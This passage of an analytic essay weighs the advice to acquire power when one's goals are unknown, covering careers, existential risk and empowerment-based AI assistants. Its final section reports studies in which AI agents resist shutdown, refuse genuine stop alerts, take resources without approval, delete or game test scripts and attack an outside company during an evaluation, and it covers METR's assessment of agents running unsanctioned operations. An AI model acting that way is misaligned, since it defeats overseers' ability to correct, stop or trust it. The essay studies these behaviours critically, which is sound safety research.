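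This is a fair defence of the theory, but it makes the rule much less useful. People who don't know their goals want a shortcut because they can't do the full calculation. Advice to acquire whatever leaves them best placed after counting every drawback applies to any decision and still requires that calculation. Gallow's complaint about free birthday candles applies here too, since power with all its drawbacks subtracted is useful by definition.

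Corruption is also harder to account for than the other drawbacks, because it affects the judgement of the person estimating it. Suppose a politician puts the chance that high office would corrupt her at 5%. If Yudkowsky is right, she would probably give a low figure whether or not it was accurate. In the discussion of *Harmful Options*, he notes that letting people decide when to trust their own choices would not solve the problem, because they may be no better at that decision. A fixed rule against certain ways of getting power may then work better than a calculation, as long as she adopts it before she is tempted.

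The shortcut still works well for something like the traveller's £300. She doesn't have to compare destinations until she reaches the gate, and nobody will take precautions against her because she has the money. Her holiday also has a last day, so she will notice if she has spent nothing. The shortcut is much less reliable for authority over other people, who may resist, and for a student who takes up a new instrument every year. Using it in those cases would mean ignoring large drawbacks, which people have to work out even if they still don't know what they want.

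## Advice for careers, for humanity and for machine assistants

The undecided traveller doesn't know what she wants until she reaches the gate, and then she spends her own money. When people give the choose-power rule as serious advice, the person who is uncertain, the person who learns the goal and the person who uses the resources are often different people, or the same person at very different times. A graduate who builds up influence may use it decades later, when she wants different things. People who try to protect humanity's future leave the choices to descendants they will never meet. A machine assistant may lack information about the goal of the person it helps, even when that person is sure of it.

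### Careers

80,000 Hours advises people who want to do as much good as possible with their careers. Its early post *How important is keeping your options open?* concludes that for most of these people, keeping options open matters at least as much as the good their job does right away. Someone who started work fifty years before the post would have worried mainly about nuclear war, and could not have predicted that AIDS and climate change would become major problems. A person's values might also change, for example if she decides that animals matter much more than she had thought.

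The figures come from an informal poll of several people who had worked on comparing causes. The writer asked them how much more effective they expected the top recommendation of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to be in two years. Their answers ranged from 50% to 300%. The writer infers that if careers are similar, a person who can't switch causes in two years will lose 30–70% of her annual impact. If this continued for ten years, someone who could switch would achieve about six times as much.

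The figure is near six if, every two years, researchers find a cause twice as effective as the previous best. Over five two-year periods, someone who always switches to the best known cause achieves 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units, compared with 5 for someone who never switches. More than half of the 31 comes from the last two years. If each new cause is only 50% better than the last, switching achieves about 2.6 times as much as staying. If researchers find one cause that is twice as effective and then nothing better, it achieves 1.8 times as much. The large estimate therefore depends on researchers making equally big discoveries for a decade. The people in the poll had worked on that research, so they may have been optimistic.

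The poll was also about donations. A donor can switch charities in five minutes, much faster than a nurse can become an economist. According to the post, the case is less clear for careers, and flexibility is a reason to consider earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate.

A donor can learn from other people's research whatever job she has, but she usually has to try a job to find out whether she is good at it. The post therefore recommends trial and error. It adds that committing to a demanding job can keep options open, because succeeding at it brings skills and contacts that lead to other jobs. 80,000 Hours calls these skills and contacts, together with credentials, career capital.

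80,000 Hours later shifted its emphasis to particular skills. It argued in a newer post that effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and act on the best ways to help others, lacked people with skills such as AI safety research. In *The career and the community* (2019), a response to that post, Richard Ngo worried that readers would neglect the rest of career capital. For example, he was excited about the policy think tank CSET largely because its team had excellent networks and credentials and knew how American politics worked.

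Ngo argued that most effective altruists should spend at least their first few years building career capital, often outside the movement's own organisations. He guessed that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become a net benefit to an employer. He thought the same person might be more than ten times as valuable to the movement after some years elsewhere as at graduation, though he was very uncertain.

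But a graduate choosing between two jobs would improve in either, so she should compare the two careers with each other, not her later self with her present self. Suppose she would do no good during five years at a bank, but could then achieve 10 units of good a year for 35 years, for a total of 350. At a charity she would achieve 1 unit a year for five years and 8 a year for the next 35, for a total of 285. The bank is only about 23% better, even though it makes her ten times as productive as she was at graduation. The charity is better if there is more than about a 19% chance that she will never move on from the bank to do good. Ngo accepts that people's values may drift when they work among colleagues who don't share them.

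His best example is a career at the World Bank. Having effective altruists among its senior executives would be very useful, but nobody can responsibly tell a student to stake her career on becoming one. After a couple of years there, she should have a much better idea of her chances. If they look poor, she can try another field or take what she has learned to a charity.

Ngo warns that many people keep building career capital without ever using it for their real goals. *The repugnant conclusion about effective altruism*, a blog post, argues that effective altruism gives them no reason to stop. It summarises 80,000 Hours' advice as three stages: explore, build career capital, then work on one of the world's most pressing problems. But the person with the most power is arguably in the best position to do good, so someone ready for the third stage could still do more good by gaining more power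 first. The post concludes that most people will never reach that stage and can only be kind and try to do well at work.

This leaves out the fact that careers end. Suppose a woman does no good while she builds career capital, but each year of building adds 10% to what she can achieve in every later year. If she has n years left, another year of building is worthwhile only if 1.1 × (n − 1) is greater than n, which is true when n is above 11. So she should stop building with 11 years to go. If each year adds only 5%, she should stop with 21 years to go. If each year adds 5% but also carries a 3% chance that she will lose interest in doing good, she should start helping people at once, even at the beginning of a 40-year career.

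The blog post is more convincing when it points out that career capital is relative. It mentions a research training programme that accepts between 4% and 7% of applicants. If every applicant spends another year collecting credentials, the programme will still accept the same number. The extra year may be a good choice for any one applicant but a waste for the group, unless it also makes them better researchers.

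### Humanity

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applies similar reasoning to humanity. He argues that if we are deeply unsure what our ultimate aims should be, we should protect, and ideally improve, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer the future towards it. This requires preventing existential catastrophes, which he defines as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or its permanent and drastic failure to achieve its potential.

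Bostrom also argues from the number of people who could live in the future. Using a conservative estimate, he calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. This argument holds only if future lives would be good on the whole, whereas the argument about unknown aims is meant to appeal even to people who aren't sure what a good future would be.

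In this argument, people alive now are uncertain, but their descendants will do most of the learning and choosing. It is as if the traveller left her £300 to an unborn granddaughter, who will know more about the available holidays but may spend the money on something her grandmother would have hated.

*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a master's thesis in philosophy, develops this objection. Preventing extinction doesn't make people wise, and the thesis argues that survival has option value only if future people are both able and motivated to change course when the future looks bad. If they are that wise and well coordinated, the future will probably be good anyway, so they will rarely need to. The bad futures that worry us mostly come from people who are powerful but unwise, and such people wouldn't use the option to change course.

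The option to stop might add little to the value of survival. Suppose there is an even chance that our descendants will be wise and powerful. If they are, the future has a 98% chance of being worth 10. In the other 2% of cases, it would be worth −10, but they would notice and bring humanity to a peaceful end, for a value of 0. That option adds only 0.1 to the expected value of survival. Whether survival is better than extinction then depends almost entirely on the futures in which our descendants are unwise, which would have to be worth more than −9.8 on average.

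The thesis is convincing about whether to continue, but Bostrom was also talking about what to do with the future if we have one. Suppose wise descendants could devote it to either of two projects, one worth 10 and the other worth nothing, and nobody alive today can tell which is which. If we commit them to one project now, the future is worth 5 on average, but if they can find out first, it is worth 10. The option to choose later is valuable in exactly the cases where, according to the thesis, we can expect things to go well. It gives us a reason to keep our descendants alive, help them become wiser, and avoid decisions they can't reverse.

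Bostrom's paper recommends that altruists follow a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that this can lead to bad decisions because there are other ways to influence the distant future. Considering only the chance of an excellent future would make sense if every likely future were either excellent or nearly worthless. But suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future is worth 50 on average if it does. Raising that 50 to 60 adds 8 to the expected value, as much as raising the chance of survival to 96%.

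### Not knowing what distant effects will be

All this assumes that we can tell which actions are likely to leave our descendants better placed. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) discusses people who can't, whom philosophers call clueless. We are clueless about an action's distant effects if we don't know whether they will be good or bad, or how likely they are. We might be clueless even about the effects of getting up early, because an early riser may do more work, and her work might influence a student who later holds political power. Even if getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe, staying in bed might have a 10⁻¹⁴ chance, and nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities well enough to compare them.

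Someone who follows the choose-power rule will want to gather evidence before deciding. But Thorstad and Mogensen point out that gathering evidence is also an action, and that we are about as clueless about its distant effects as about those of most other actions.

The same problem affects capacity-building, which means gaining money, knowledge or influence so that people who share our values can use it later. Building a movement to warn people about AI may attract others who want to develop it faster. Helping a democratic country win a race to build advanced AI may give democratic values more influence, but may also make the race less careful. Even saving quietly, which looks safer, has drawbacks, because saved money can't pay for a project that has to happen this year, and other people may copy the saver and delay their own gifts. The saver will probably choose better when she knows more,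 but she has to decide now whether the effects of waiting are likely to be good overall.

Being clueless is different from thinking two options are equally good. If she thought saving and giving were exactly equal, an extra £10 for saving could persuade her to save. But if she doesn't know how to weigh large effects on each side, the £10 won't help her decide.

We usually have a lot of evidence about an action's distant effects, pointing in different directions. It would be a remarkable coincidence if this evidence balanced exactly, so we usually can't ignore unknown effects on the grounds that they cancel out, as some people expect. Thorstad and Mogensen accept that reasoning for actions where we have no evidence about distant effects, such as helping an old woman across the road.

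Another reply is that every decision, even what to have for lunch, has consequences nobody thought of, and people still manage to decide. Thorstad and Mogensen suggest that clueless people can often reasonably use heuristics, simple rules that leave out much of the relevant information, including information about the distant future. "Keep some savings" might be one of these. I think it is a good rule for a holiday or a career, because generations of people have found out within a few years whether saving helped them, but nobody has comparable experience of how saving affects the next million years.

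If this is right, cluelessness removes a reason for capacity-building but gives us no reason to do the opposite, since we are just as clueless about the distant effects of spending everything now. It also doesn't affect the traveller's decision, because she wants a good week, which doesn't depend on the distant future.

### Empowerment

A machine assistant may not know what a person wants, even if the person does. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which researchers have since used to build assistants for this situation. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future states:

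empowerment = max I(a; s′)

Here a is a sequence of the agent's next n actions, and s′ is the state of the world after them. Their mutual information, I(a; s′), is the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces our uncertainty about the resulting state. It depends on how often the agent chooses each sequence, and "max" means that we use the frequencies that make it largest.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A woman facing four doors to four different rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all the doors lead to the same room, she has zero. She also has zero if a guard ignores her choice and sends her to one of the four rooms at random, because her choice doesn't affect where she ends up.

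*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay on AI safety, argues that a safe AI system would not have to learn our values in detail, because it could empower us instead. Such a system would apply the choose-power rule on our behalf. Because it is uncertain about our goals, it would acquire options for us and let us choose among them.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, uses "effective" empowerment, which is based on how the person actually behaves instead of the best possible choice of frequencies. It proves that, under certain assumptions, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, greater empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for the person's average reward across the goals she might have. This result is useful, but it guarantees only a minimum, and only for the average. An assistant could raise that minimum from 2 to 3 while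 the average reward falls from 8 to 6, and a person with an unusual goal could do worse still.

### Helping people without knowing their goals

*AvE* (2020), by Yuqing Du and colleagues, describes what they believe was the first successful use of empowerment to assist real people. Their assistant helps a person reach her goal herself by removing obstacles, rather than taking her there. In their experiments, guessing the goal worked better when the assistant had a short and correct list of possible goals, but empowerment could work much better when the list was long or wrong. For example, a porter who thinks a traveller is going to either the Alps or Crete can, if he is right, watch which way she walks and take her bag to the right desk. If she is actually going to Leeds, he would help her more by moving the trolleys out of her way.

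*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants, which suggest the next piece of code as someone types. These assistants often start well and then write the wrong function, so the programmer has to find and fix the mistake. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

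They reasoned that when a person types something predictable, her typing has little effect on what the program becomes, so she has little empowerment at that moment. Their method cuts off an existing program at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of the text that follows, and the method finds the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next three words have probabilities of 95%, 90% and 90%. The first two together have a probability of about 86%, and all three about 77%, so the assistant learns to suggest two words and stop.

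Ellis and colleagues first tested this with a language model playing the programmer. On 554 competition problems, the simulated programmer's success rate was more than twice as high with the best-known of their small assistants, based on Llama-3.1-8B, as with the strongest alternative. However, they had trained the assistants on code written by the same model that played the programmer, so the assistants had been trained to predict the programmer they would help. Their method still beat the alternative when a different model played the programmer.

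They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was the empowerment assistant, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per suggestion. Seventy-eight per cent said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted fewer characters from each accepted suggestion. Sixty-one per cent found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance.

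The empowerment assistant also interrupted people less. It made about 208 suggestions per person with an average length of 44 characters, while the other made about 333 with an average length of 82. These figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from the first and 21 from the second. They may have liked the empowerment assistant mainly because it was quieter, which is still a good reason. But the study measured what people preferred and kept, not whether they wrote better programs.

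### People the assistant ignores

An assistant that gives one person more options may leave others with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this in 400 simulated worlds, each a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander move towards their own goals, and an assistant tries to help the user. Some assistants try to raise the user's empowerment, and others infer her goal and help her reach it.

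Yang and colleagues compared each trained assistant with one that acts at random. They counted how often the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant:

| What the assistant can do | Raises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes beside it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes beside it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

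In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the simulation. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it would not help the user.

The difference between the two kinds of assistant was largest when they could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to stop its movements, which the assistant treated as interference. The empowerment-based assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random. The 27% figure may also be low partly because the comparison was with an assistant that acts at random, which will sometimes freeze the bystander for no reason and is therefore easy to outperform. The percentages don't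 measure how much empowerment each bystander lost.

Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to raise the total empowerment of both people. Of 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander, the new assistants increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, users reached fewer of their own goals.

### When more empowerment is not what the person wants

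Even with nobody else around, empowerment can be a poor guide to what a person wants. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which a large reward lay at the end of a narrow tunnel. An assistant that looked far enough ahead got out of the way so that the person could reach it. A more short-sighted assistant blocked the tunnel to preserve the person's options, because someone in a tunnel has fewer places to go. Such an assistant might also hide the traveller's passport at the gate, because boarding any plane rules out the other destinations.

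Empowerment also counts states regardless of how different they are to the person. Tickets to five nearly identical ski resorts give the traveller log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, while tickets to the Alps and Crete give her 1 bit. But the five resorts are worth little more to her than one, so the measure can rank the two sets of tickets in the wrong order.

An agent could also get a high score on the original measure by doing something useless, such as watching itself move in a mirror, because the measure was based on what the agent would later sense. Researchers now usually measure effects on the state of the world, which rules out this trick. A harder problem is that a simple calculation of empowerment counts options you have no practical way to find. For example, some short sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so the calculation treats that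 money as within your reach.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a different measure based on goals. The machine estimates the probability that a person would reach each goal she might have, given how people actually behave, and reduces this figure if she would have to wait. They suggest squaring these figures, adding them up and taking the logarithm to base 2. Someone who could reach either of two goals for certain has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching any of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Squaring therefore favours a few reliable options over many doubtful ones. The keystrokes add almost nothing to the total, because a person would almost never find them.

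They also combine different people's scores in a way that protects those with the least power. If I is a person's score, the combined score is −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over everyone, where a higher ξ gives more weight to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the combined score falls to about 0.68, although the simple total is still 4. As long as one person has only 1 bit, the combined score stays below 1 however much power the other has. This measure would strongly discourage a machine from trapping a bystander in a corner to help its user.

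Heitzig and Potham argue that such a machine would also tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They support this with proofs and simple imagined situations, and leave experiments to a companion paper. Their measure still gives every goal on the machine's list the same weight, so five nearly identical ski resorts can count as five goals. Whoever writes the list needs some idea of which differences people care about.

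An assistant may also need to know what kind of power a person wants. *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf* describes a case in which the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and each solar panel absorbs only one of those colours. A person who is sure it will turn green should own only green panels. If her assistant can't find out what she believes, it can split her budget the way the market does. When 60% of all spending on panels goes to green ones, it spends 60% of her budget on green and 40% on blue. She will own a tenth of the working panels whichever colour the sun turns, if her budget is a tenth of the total. This keeps her from falling behind other people, but it wastes 40% of her money if she was right about green.

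*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* admits that organisms that valued only empowerment would never mate, but it expects the values that differ most from empowerment to be the most likely to change, and warns against making them permanent. That may be a good reason not to build today's tastes into a machine that will run for a thousand years, but it is a poor reason to discourage a woman from having a child now. She will have less money and fewer free evenings for many years, and an assistant that measured only her options over those years would count this as harm, even if a child is what she wants most.

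## Whether trained AI systems seek power by default

The most direct tests so far used language models as agents, which can act as well as write, for example by running commands on a computer. These agents rarely took more power than their task required, but they were more willing to break a rule when they could not finish the task otherwise. These results bear on Omohundro's and Bostrom's forecasts, but several other behaviours look like power-seeking and have different causes.

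### What would count as evidence

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up space on a server. The agent could delete some old log files and stop. If it needs administrator rights to delete them, asking for those rights is just a step in the job. It would be stronger evidence that the agent seeks power by default if it also created a permanent administrator account for itself, and did the same when asked to schedule meetings or translate a brochure. These tasks have little in common and none of them needs such an account, but the account would be useful for many other things.

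A single case would not be enough evidence, because the agent could have set up the account for other reasons. The company may have told it to keep the server healthy, which an agent could reasonably interpret as permission. Its training text may include many administrators who set up spare accounts, so it may have copied them without having any use for the account. If a program marks the agent's work, the agent may have set up the account only to change its marks. It may also have mistaken this job for another in which somebody did ask for an account.

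Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by clarifying the instruction, removing the marking program, or making the account useless, one change at a time. An agent that creates the account as a means to an end should then stop, while one that is copying a habit may continue.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that many studies of AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend) lacked such comparisons. They compare the field to 1970s research on whether apes could learn language, in which trainers were impressed by a few striking signs and unknowingly prompted others. One of their examples is a study of models playing chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which they accept was cheating. But the study also counted some unexpected moves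 as hacks, when they may just have been bad moves.

They also object to frightening scenarios in experiments. If researchers tell a model to solve as many problems as possible and also to switch itself off, the instructions conflict, and any hesitation can look like resistance to shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might hesitate in the same way without alarming anyone.

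The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure power-seeking across many situations. An agent plays through text-based stories, picks actions from a menu, and earns reward when it reaches a goal. According to *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, the agents that learned from reward without ethical restraints were the best at reaching their goals and behaved unethically most often. The benchmark measures power by adding up scores for physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and social influence over a whole story, then averaging the totals from several playthroughs, according to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025).

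This measure includes the right kinds of resources, but it doesn't show whether the agent needed them. If a story rewards a character for getting rich, an agent that collects money is doing its task. Influence on well-being also counts as power, so healing a sick villager could raise the score. The benchmark is better evidence that agents will learn to gain power when doing so earns reward than that they will do so when the task doesn't call for it.

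### Taking more than the task needs

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, came closer to testing the second claim. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer in a closed test environment and gave them routine jobs, such as configuring a service or creating a user account. They counted a model as seeking power if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the job required. They chose jobs that a model could finish without extra power, though extra power might help.

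Each model did ten jobs in a row and repeated the series ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 jobs across all models. In one condition, the researchers warned the model they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. In another, they told it they would review its work for shortcuts. The third condition used both messages, and the fourth used neither.

Another language model read the records and flagged 51 jobs as power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these flags, or 1.4% of all jobs. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accounted for more than half of the 40 cases. Gemini could see the names of upcoming jobs, and after finishing one it sometimes started the next without waiting for instructions, guessing the task from its name. Azarm and colleagues think this confusion explains some of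 its apparent power-seeking. The other six models produced about 18 cases in 2,400 jobs, or less than 1%.

The threat of termination did not make power-seeking more common. The judge flagged 1% of jobs when the researchers used only the threat and 2% when they used neither message, a difference of about seven jobs that could easily be chance. The threat did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which often checked its pass rate and repaired earlier failures when the rate was below 70%. Azarm and colleagues call this self-preservation, but a model trying only to meet the target would do the same. Opus also did this openly and never gave itself extra access.

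Some models also refused to stop work when a security alert with the correct code told them to. Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, generally because they doubted the message was genuine. Azarm and colleagues scored this separately from power-seeking, which seems right, since an agent might refuse a suspected forgery but obey a real order. Refusing would still be a serious problem for anyone who needed to stop the agent.

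The low rates may be underestimates. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told a model to seek power, the judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can detect blatant cases. But people checked only a sample of the 2,749 jobs it cleared. If it missed power-seeking in 1% of those, the true total would be about 67 instead of 40.

### Breaking rules to finish the task

Models in the same experiment were often more inclined to cheat on the tests than to gather power. GPT-5 mini's average score for exploiting the tests was about eleven times its score for power-seeking. GPT-5.2 deleted the script meant to check its work after struggling with a job for 15 turns. Deleting a test may get an agent a better mark, but it gives the agent very little it can use for anything else.

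*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested when agents break rules by giving ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service will slow down because the team's budget is too small, and the agent has to prevent this. It can reduce the team's use of the service or request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without approval. The researchers varied the circumstances and scored runs mostly by the state in which the agent left the system, rather than by the reasons it gave.

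Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The rate depended heavily on what the shortcut would achieve:

| Circumstances | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route works | 1.9% |
| The same, but the prompt calls the task critical | 1.9% |
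| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, and it is useful | 8.1% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it is useless | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, but the official route doesn't work | 17.6% |

The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is the best evidence here that the agents were choosing means to an end. The rules allowed both kinds, so an agent just copying a habit would probably have taken them about equally often.

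But agents took the shortcut most often when they could not finish the task without it. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after trying the permitted measures, and it transferred exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the same kind of shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 broke a rule, but an agent seeking credits for their general usefulness would have had a reason to take more than 500.

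Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed 83 cases in which the agent used a shortcut to pursue its task. In 74 of these, it had tried the official route first. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, the official route did not work, and the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the rules, and to the same number when they instead gave the agents an approved way to report the obstacle. Some agents may therefore have broken the rules partly because they saw no acceptable way to leave the task undone.

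A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when about 700 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly interested in understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less in stealing the answers.

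If this is right, the attack was a step towards passing one evaluation. Information about a particular scorer is nearly worthless elsewhere, so the incident is stronger evidence that agents will exploit a scoring rule than that they seek power in general. Even with this narrow aim, the agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their assigned tasks. METR's finding on motive is provisional. Its investigators read more than a thousand very long records by relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and their data was missing a small part of the relevant activity.

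In a June progress report, before the attack, METR (2026) had described a similar pattern. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

### When researchers change the prompt

Whether a model resists shutdown can depend on how its prompt is worded. In 2025, Palisade Research gave models arithmetic problems and warned them partway through that their machine was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 23.4% of runs, even though the prompt had asked it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models were unsure which instruction took priority, and reported that the resistance disappeared when the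 prompt made this clear.

A one-week project published by BlueDot, a training organisation, tested both findings on o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt, and in none with a prompt that clearly gave shutdown priority. A small tendency to resist could remain, because a model that resisted 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never resisting in 100 runs.

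Ambiguity only partly explains the behavior, since Palisade's prompt had already told the model to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". But the result is good evidence against a strong desire to survive for its own sake, because a clearer sentence about priorities should not remove such a desire.

Instrumental convergence doesn't require such a desire, though. A model that stays on to finish its arithmetic is doing what Omohundro predicted of his chess robot, on a smaller scale. An agent might work out separately in each task that staying on would help, and it would then resist shutdown across many tasks even if it had no lasting goal. That would be less worrying if a clear instruction always took precedence, and much more worrying if training had given the agent a goal that no prompt could override. An experiment in which the prompt supplies the goal can't show whether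 training will do that.

It is also hard to say what a model does by default because its answers depend on the prompt. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) tested models on 76 written scenarios from an earlier benchmark, on subjects such as avoiding shutdown and self-copying. Each prompt had a short ending that either encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act or told it to be open and accept being overruled. A version of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions endorsed strategies such as avoiding shutdown in 81.69% of its answers with the first ending and 2.82% with the second. For a version of the same size without that training, the figures were 60% and about 25%.

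Hoscilowicz did not report what the models did without either ending, so his figures do not include a default rate. They also measure what a model wrote about an imagined situation, which may differ from what it would do with real tools. But they suggest that training a model to follow instructions makes this behaviour easier to suppress and easier for someone else to bring out.

Imitation is harder to rule out than ambiguity, because models learn from human writing. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned a human reluctance to let others come to harm. Protecting another system does not obviously help a model with its own task, so that protection would not be an instrumental goal.

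Power-seeking learned by imitation could still be dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the training text is full of human schemes for gaining resources and power, which a model could adapt to its own situation. But if agents seek power because people in stories do, we can't infer that an agent trained on something quite different would also seek it. Bostrom's prediction was meant to cover both kinds of agent.

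### Longer tasks and longer-term goals

The benefits of power often take time to add up, and these experiments were short. Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes to get extra access to a computer, which then saves it one minute on every later job. With nine jobs left it would lose 11 minutes, but with 1,000 left it would gain more than 16 hours. Over ten jobs, as in *SysAdmin*, an agent that takes the access whenever it is worthwhile would behave exactly like one that never takes it. The low rates are therefore fairly good evidence about short jobs, but weak evidence about an agent that runs a business for five years. This is why Carlsmith's conditions for dangerous power-seeking include goals that extend far enough into the future.

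In *SchemeArena* (2026), adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt raised the rate of scheming to between 74% and 81% in all four models tested. But researchers supplied the goal, so this result doesn't show whether agents will develop long-term goals that nobody gave them.

Testing whether trained AI systems seek power by default would require experiments on training because, as Turner pointed out, an agent's reward need not become its goal. Researchers could train copies of one model on long projects with very different rewards, then give them all the same new job and the chance to take money or computing power the job didn't need. If nearly all of them took it, whatever their training had rewarded, this would be strong evidence for instrumental convergence. Azarm et al. and Wiedermann-Möller et al. instead compared finished models under different conditions, which can show what affects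 an agent's choices but not how training would change its goals.

More capable models may seek power less because they follow instructions better, or more because they find more uses for it and persist for longer. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on hard jobs after four or five turns, so its clean record in *SysAdmin* may reflect a lack of persistence more than restraint. Across all seven models, the rate of power-seeking was 8.7% in jobs that took 16 to 20 turns and 1% in jobs that took five or fewer, although confusion in the Gemini models may explain part of this difference. With Hoscilowicz's restraining ending, the larger instruction-trained Qwen3 model did slightly better than the smaller one (2.82% versus 4.23%), but the difference is about one answer.

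A more capable model may also be better at recognising a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 records out of 1,680 with clear signs that the model suspected a test. But they could not detect unexpressed suspicions, so good behaviour in a test might not carry over to a situation the model believed was real.

Even a low rate can matter if an agent does enough jobs. GPT-5 mini had a corrected rate of 0.28%. If each job carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one case in 1,000 jobs would be about 94%. However, the judge's most common finding in *SysAdmin* was an unauthorised change to the computer's environment, which usually falls far short of an attempt to escape human control.

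METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers the more serious possibility that agents inside AI companies might start running without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, although each company could redact its own information or withdraw without saying so. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small operation of this kind, but not the means to make it very hard to stop. It expected such operations to become considerably harder to stop within months. An agent might start one just to finish a difficult job and have little reason to continue it afterwards, whereas an agent with a goal that extended over years would have a reason to keep it going and to acquire whatever that required.
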